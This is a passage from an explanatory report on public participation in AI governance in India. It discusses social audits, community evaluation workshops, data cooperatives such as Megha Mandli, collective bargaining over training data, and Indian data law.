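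The draft also proposes that at least a quarter of village auditors come from Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe households, historically the most excluded groups, and that auditors work outside their home area. These rules should help limit domination by local elites, but they do not guarantee that a frightened labourer will complain at a hearing.

The draft has gaps when applied to AI. It lists more than a dozen kinds of record, from attendance rolls to bills, and none concerns software, although auditors could ask for "any other documents" they need. Seven months is also a long time to wait for a pension, so payments would have to resume while the investigation continued. A supplier could update its software several times between audits.

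Deadlines also need staff to enforce them. Kidambi says that in some years the central government sent audit units no money, and many states hardly try. In 2025–26, auditors reported 264,546 cases of financial misappropriation in Andhra Pradesh and 93 in Gujarat, which has more people. Rajasthan, where social audits began, reported 1,651. These figures reflect the quality of the auditing more than the honesty of officials. According to LatestLaws' *Ministry of Rural Development invites comments on draft rules*, the government may link part of each state's funding to compliance with the audit requirement. This could produce more audits, but a state could presumably comply by holding audits that find nothing.

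### Communities evaluating AI

Nobody has tested community evaluation of AI on anything like this scale. *Beyond Bias* (2026) describes one of the larger recent efforts, which involved more than 200 participants and 24 organisations from the United States, Britain, the EU and India. Over nine workshops, people built datasets together, tested prompts and adapted image models using small amounts of new data. They also helped write a manifesto on matters such as fair pay and community control. After each workshop, the organisers updated one or both of their tools, an image trainer and a video generator.

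The participants changed something, which is more than most consultations achieve. But this was closer to joint design than to evaluation, and the organisers owned the tools and could decide which suggestions to accept. People who come to workshops on culture and AI are also unlikely to be representative of the public. A group of 200 people would find it much harder to get a large company or a welfare ministry to change something if it had not invited them.

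Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, notes concern among researchers about "participation-washing", where an organisation uses public involvement to make a decision look legitimate. He responds with an open atlas of participatory AI projects, to which people can add corrections and disputes. It starts from 95 projects that other researchers had collected. The atlas could make empty claims of participation easier to challenge, provided that participants, and not only organisers, hear about it.

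Kapoor and Davies brought together many people working on these problems in February 2026, at the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS). Connected by Data manages the symposium, which began a year earlier as an independent side event at the Paris summit. The New Delhi programme included a round table on transparency and data protection law as a basis for participation, according to PAIRS (2026). CoRE Stack, an Indian project that builds tools for managing land and water, counted more than 90 presentations. Speakers discussed how companies describe data labelling and content moderation as participation, though this work is labour and the workers are often treated badly. They also discussed the risks of leaving AI systems without human oversight, and how generative AI may change the culture and values of the next generation.

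CoRE Stack's presentation used the slogan "More participation, less AI". Its app, Commons Connect, uses AI to map changes in land cover, water and crops. Villagers compare the maps with what they know of the ground before planning how to manage their water, and staff rarely mention AI to them. The process comes close to what Kapoor wants because residents can reject what the software produces. In its own assessment, CoRE Stack says the process has improved people's understanding of their land and drawn attention to caste inequalities in access to resources, but it gives no example of a village that changed its plans as a result.

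### Scale and data centres

All these methods are slow compared with the spread of a chatbot, and Kapoor thinks the gap is partly deliberate. On Computer Says Maybe, she repeated someone else's remark that "you can't govern and scale at the same time". She argued that companies and governments try to reach an enormous number of users so that nobody can withdraw the technology afterwards, and that by then a regulator can make only small corrections. She also distrusts the numbers, saying that some 800 million Indians may have a mobile phone but nobody can tell from that how many use it or what for.

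If she is right, social audits come too late, because they examine a scheme that is already running. The public would need some power before launch, for instance to refuse a pilot or set conditions for expanding it. Kapoor and Davies do ask for participation throughout the life of an AI system. But social audits, which have the most evidence behind them of the three proposals, work only after launch.

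Kapoor probably overstates how permanent large systems are. MGNREGA gave work to almost 40 million households in 2011–12, and Parliament still replaced it, though with a similar system. A government can undo a very large system when it wants to, but the system's users usually cannot. Kapoor's host, Alix Dunn, said she had often heard the argument that a system that helps tens of millions of people may be worth having even if it harms some. That depends on how bad the harm is and whether the people harmed can get it put right, which a social audit could help to find out.

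Data centres are a test of whether communities can act before construction. In the Deccan Herald, Kapoor and Davies wrote that growing protests showed a backlash was "imminent" where people had no democratic say, and linked to a report on Malaysia's first such protest. Kapoor forecast that, without organisers, India would see no comparable resistance for 12 to 18 months. That period runs into 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast, which would also be hard to disprove because most protests have organisers. The history of social audits at least supports her view that communities need organisers. The labourers in Rajasthan had the support of MKSS, and when Andhra Pradesh set up audits, it brought in Kidambi, who had learned the method in Rajasthan.

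## Who decides how data is used to build AI

A social audit can examine software only after officials have begun to use it. Control over data could give people influence earlier, because developers need data to build the software. Privacy laws mostly give that control to individuals, who can agree or refuse to let an organisation use information about them. Kapoor thinks this leaves a large gap, because data about a place or a group can affect people who aren't named in it.

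### The limits of individual consent

In her 2022 Mozilla Foundation interview, Kapoor used maps as her example. A satellite image of a district doesn't identify anyone, so no resident has to agree to it. But a construction company may use the image to decide where to invest, and the data may affect rents and access to schools.

People can suffer from too little of this data or too much. Unmapped neighbourhoods, like those in Bangalore, may lack street lamps and pavements as well as customers. A religious minority may have the opposite problem, because a government can collect data to target its members for discrimination. Kapoor said there were many examples of this but did not name one.

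Individual consent can fail even when data is personal. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, give the example of someone who uploads their DNA to a genealogy site and exposes relatives who never agreed. Mishra and Agarwal (2026), in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India*, point out that companies and governments can profile a group even from anonymised data, and that existing laws do not protect group privacy.

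### Stewards and fiduciaries

The intermediary Kapoor wants for such data would also negotiate with governments and technology companies. It would have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the community's interest. She told Mozilla there was "immense value" in sharing data under the community's direction, but she also said that such intermediaries did not yet exist in any meaningful, regulated form.

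Kapoor and Whitt (2021), in *Nudging Towards Data Equity*, argued that data stewards and digital fiduciaries could make society more equal by giving people more say in decisions about data. They drew on research into how communities manage environmental resources. The comparison is limited because copying a dataset leaves the original intact, whereas overfishing destroys a fishery. The harm comes from how someone uses the copy, and the community that the data came from may never see that use. Kapoor and Whitt acknowledged that researchers still had to study how well stewards worked in practice.

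One possible form is a data trust. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit*, by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, describes trusts in which members agree on the terms and professional trustees manage the data and negotiate over its use. GPAI commissioned Aapti and the Open Data Institute to study how to set up such trusts. Kapoor's later work concentrates on cooperatives, possibly because they give members more direct authority than trusts do.

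### How a data cooperative would work

A hypothetical cooperative has 1,000 members, all women who farm in a dry, hilly district. Each woman joins voluntarily and has one vote, however much land she farms. The members record what they sow, when it rains and how much they harvest. The cooperative checks and pools these records, removes the names and controls who can see the originals.

The members then vote on what outsiders may do with the data. They might allow crop advice but forbid sales to insurers, who could use the records to raise premiums. When an AI developer asks for the data to train a farming assistant, the cooperative's negotiators offer a one-year licence for 1 million rupees. They also ask for free use of the assistant, a ban on resale and a list of the models trained on the records.

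If collecting and storing the data costs 400,000 rupees, 600,000 remain. The members can take 600 rupees each or spend the money together, perhaps on a weather station. The members can refuse the deal if the developer will not accept the ban on resale. A woman who leaves the cooperative should be able to remove her records from future licences, although the developer may already have trained a model on them.

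### Megha Mandli

The closest real case is Megha Mandli, a women's farming cooperative in Gujarat that belongs to SEWA's cooperative federation. In October 2022, according to Data2X's *In Conversation Part II* (2022), it had 1,001 members, all from tribal and indigenous communities, and had been running for 12 years. IT for Change's *SEWA Cooperative Federation Baseline Survey Report* covers 130 of its members, mostly subsistence farmers, and records their farming, finances and access to digital technology.

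SEWA planned a platform to give members information on seeds, fertiliser and prices, and to link them directly to markets. Salonie Muralidhara Hiriyur, a consultant to the federation, told Data2X that nobody yet knew what the platform would look like, because the women would decide. She expected local centres to collect data and pass it to the cooperative, which would return advice to the farmers.

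Kapoor was more interested in credit. In 2022 she and Bapu Vaitla of Data2X, which works on data about women and girls, led a working group that chose the cooperative Megha as its test case. After visiting Megha, Kapoor and her colleague Shefali Girish suggested that pooled records could persuade lenders that its members were creditworthy. This might help women whom banks have no information about, but lenders could also use the records to see which members had struggled to repay.

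Accounts differ on what happened next. Brookings' *Data co-ops*, a commentary from the working group, says that a women's farming cooperative in Gujarat, presumably Megha, "is pooling" income and credit histories. But Kapoor and Vaitla (2022), in *17 Rooms 2022 Global Flagship Supplemental Room Document*, called the credit scheme a hypothesis and still planned to find out whether the farmers were willing to share their data. Their account is more detailed and probably more reliable. In March 2026, Project Liberty Institute's *Unlocking Data Cooperative Opportunities in South East Asia* described Aapti's work with Megha as "exploring the value proposition".

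Megha is therefore a real farming cooperative, but there is little evidence that it became a data cooperative. None of these accounts mentions a loan obtained using pooled data, a sale of data to a developer or any income for members from their records.

### What operates elsewhere

| Organisation | Data | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Megha Mandli, India | Farm, income and credit records | Explored and partly designed |
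| Enyorata Loviluku, Tanzania | Women's financial data | Works as a cooperative that can receive credit; Aapti supported its move to a formal data cooperative |
| MiData and Salus Coop, Europe | Members' health data | Brookings lists both as successful examples |
| Credit Union Data Exchange, United States | Anonymised records from credit unions, which are member-owned banks | Formed in 2023; pools data and has a scheme for selling access |

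The American exchange has the most developed business model. Approved investors, retailers and financial technology firms can pay for access, and after covering its running costs, the exchange shares the remaining money with the credit unions. But credit union executives fill its board, so a customer may have a vote in her own credit union but no direct say over who buys the pooled data.

Nicole, Vance-Law and Mishra (2025) say in *How UNGA 80 Could Shift Power in the Data Economy* that Indian farmers already use data cooperatives to strengthen markets for climate-resilient crops, and describe such cooperatives as "operating businesses with measurable impact". They name no Indian cooperative and give no measurements, so these claims are hard to check. Aapti helped to organise the meeting they reported on, and much of the writing on data cooperatives comes from organisations that promote them.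 None of it describes a cooperative negotiating with an AI developer over training data, which is the step that matters most to Kapoor's argument.

### Women's trust and the "big public"

Brookings argues for adding data to the work of existing women's cooperatives rather than starting new ones, because the members already trust each other and know how to make decisions together. Aapti's research on women's trust supports part of this argument. According to Data2X, cooperatives and self-help groups also help women avoid fraud.

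Individual consent also assumes that each woman has her own phone. Hiriyur said that a rural household often has one phone, which the men use. SEWA Cooperative Federation's *Agricultural extension services can support women farmers* adds that men seldom pass on what they learn to the rest of the family. In *Trustworthy Women*, Aapti's Ava Haidar describes how health workers, childcare workers and women who act as local bank agents connect rural people to digital services. A cooperative could do similar work for data. But a woman may agree to share her records because she trusts the person asking, without understanding what a developer will do with them, which makes the fiduciary duty more important.

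Kapoor calls people who bargain collectively in this way a "big public", a counterweight to big technology companies and big government. Her related idea of micro-sovereignty draws on community broadband in Brazil and Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independently managed servers. These examples show that communities can run infrastructure, but running it does not give them control of the data. Mastodon users can choose who manages their server, but a company can still copy their public posts.

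### Individual rights, state datasets and open licences

Supporters of individual data rights can reasonably object to Kapoor that a personal right protects a woman from her neighbours as well as from a company. If 900 members of the hypothetical cooperative vote to sell health records, the other 100 should not lose control of theirs. The cooperative could require both a vote and each member's consent before sharing personal records. Collective decisions are more useful for maps, averages and other data that no individual can withdraw.

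A state can collect far more data than a village cooperative, and it can make companies share theirs. Mishra and Agarwal say India treats non-personal data mainly as a national economic resource, which the government wants to make available to Indian companies so that they depend less on foreign ones. For a start-up that cannot afford to collect its own data, this could be worth much more than a set of separate local licences. A state system can also give people some control. According to Nicole, Vance-Law and Mishra, Estonia's X-Road network lets citizens decide which services may see their data and check who has looked at it.

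But a minority may need protection from its government more than from any other organisation. Mishra and Agarwal warn that the Indian framework gives the state too much power to order data sharing and leaves the role of intermediaries unclear.

Open licensing would let anybody use the data. It suits information such as rainfall records, because one developer's use takes nothing from another's, and a charge might keep out a university or small company. But large companies can use open data too, and they have more computing power and money to profit from it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) suggests a compromise: opening data to everyone except the market leaders. This would be fairer to small developers, but the cooperative would have to check whether small licensees had passed the data to large companies.

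### The economics of bargaining

Vincent and colleagues note that information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so its price in a competitive market falls towards zero. Producers have been able to earn money because copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting useful insights slowed the copying. AI makes extracting insights much easier, so more of the value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit the information. If people can no longer earn money from producing information, they may produce less or keep more of it secret.

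The paper proposes that large groups hold information through trusted representatives, who would release it on agreed terms. It is mainly about journalists, researchers and artists, but it also includes communities. It makes an economic argument and does not test whether such bargaining raises anyone's income.

In the farming example, the women have more bargaining power as a group. Suppose the developer needs records from any 900 of the 1,000 women. It can do without any one of them, so a woman bargaining alone can charge almost nothing. If all 1,000 bargain together, the developer cannot build the model without their agreement, and they can ask for a share of the model's value.

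But the developer may be able to replace the whole group. If farmers in a similar district would sell their records for 300,000 rupees, the developer has little reason to pay the first cooperative 1 million. If the cooperative matched that lower price, it would lose 100,000 rupees. The two districts could bargain together, but competition authorities might then treat them as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to make clear that such alliances are legal, though they acknowledge that a labour cartel would also be unhealthy for markets. There is a precedent in US competition law, which gives farming cooperatives special recognition.

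A cooperative will have the most bargaining power when its data is rare, such as recordings of a language with few speakers or the results of growing a local crop. Millions of people whose photographs and posts resemble everyone else's will find it much harder to negotiate.

### Practical objections

Many developers already have the data. Deleting a file does not remove what a trained model has learned from it, and retraining a large model is expensive. Nicole, Vance-Law and Mishra reply that AI companies are running out of easily accessible web data and increasingly need carefully prepared datasets. Farmers would also have new data on harvests and prices to offer each season. Demand for new data helps people who have some to sell, but anyone whose old work or photographs were already used to train a model would need a remedy from a court or legislature.

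Cooperative law is another obstacle, because lawmakers wrote it for physical assets. A dairy cooperative knows whose milk it has received, and a farmer who leaves keeps her cow. It is less clear who owns a record of a field that a whole family works, or what a departing member can take back. Nicole, Vance-Law and Mishra want new rules on ownership and profit sharing. Until such rules exist, an existing cooperative could settle some of these questions in its contracts with members, though those contracts would not bind a company that scraped the data without permission.

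Most pilots also depend on grants. A three-year Canadian grant paid for the Megha project, and the Rockefeller Foundation funded Data2X to help design a data cooperative for Indian women farmers. Cooperatives that start with subsidies can last. Federal loans helped rural Americans form electricity cooperatives in the 1930s, and member-owned utilities now serve 42 million people. But those cooperatives sold electricity, which households paid for every month. A data cooperative still has to find a regular buyer or provide a service its members will pay for.

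A cooperative's leaders may not represent all its members. Down To Earth's *Only 1 in 4 marginal farmers in India linked to cooperatives* reports that 2.125 million women were registered members of Indian cooperatives but only 3,355 sat on their boards. Women run Megha, but better-educated members could still dominate it. Most of India's poorest farmers have no cooperative to represent them.

The Mozilla Foundation describes another, hypothetical risk: staff of a ride-hailing company could pose as drivers, join the drivers' data cooperative and vote for policies that suit the company. Membership checks, elections and published contracts would reduce these risks but add to the cost, and members would need enough technical help to understand the contracts.

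### Where Indian law stands

India came close to recognising Kapoor's idea. According to PRS Legislative Research, which summarises policy for legislators, a government-appointed committee held that communities could exercise rights over non-personal data. The committee also wanted people to be able to opt out of having their personal data anonymised. Its proposal did not give communities a right they could enforce. Lele reported in Business Standard that the government published a draft policy in 2022 centred on sharing government data, with a new India Data Management Office to manage the rules. Mishra and Agarwal found in January 2026 that India's framework still rested largely on policy documents, not binding legislation.

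Personal data has stronger protection, at least in law. India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 and issued its rules in November 2025, but the rules take effect in stages until May 2027, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, which leaves out much of what AI companies collect from the web.

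The law may soon change. In August 2026, Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the government had decided to consult on and start drafting AI legislation, after saying as recently as December 2025 that it preferred to rely on existing laws. On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, taking the preliminary view that a copyright exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. The court did not rule on personal or community data, but a village with no recognised right in its data will probably find it even harder to stop a developer from using it than ANI, which has clear rights in its articles.

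### The Data20 proposal

Kapoor has also looked for support above the national level. *Call to Action* (Kapoor, Bioni and Diepeveen, June 2024) proposed a Data20 forum within the G20. The G20 already has separate groups for business, labour, women, civil society and think tanks, all of which discuss data. The new forum would bring them together to share research and coordinate their recommendations. The paper also proposed an expert committee that would serve across at least three G20 presidencies, so that the work would not start again each year.

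Kapoor and her co-authors asked Brazil, which then held the G20 presidency, to begin with a consultation. The committee would give data governance some of the continuity that the AI summits lack. The G20 works by consensus and its conclusions are not binding. Kapoor and her co-authors saw this as an advantage because it encourages open discussion, but a farming cooperative would still need a national law to make a developer negotiate. In November 2025, Kapoor was still trying to influence the G20 through a policy brief (Mishra, Nicole and colleagues, 2025), which recommended using decentralised, open-source systems to build people's control over data into digital infrastructure.
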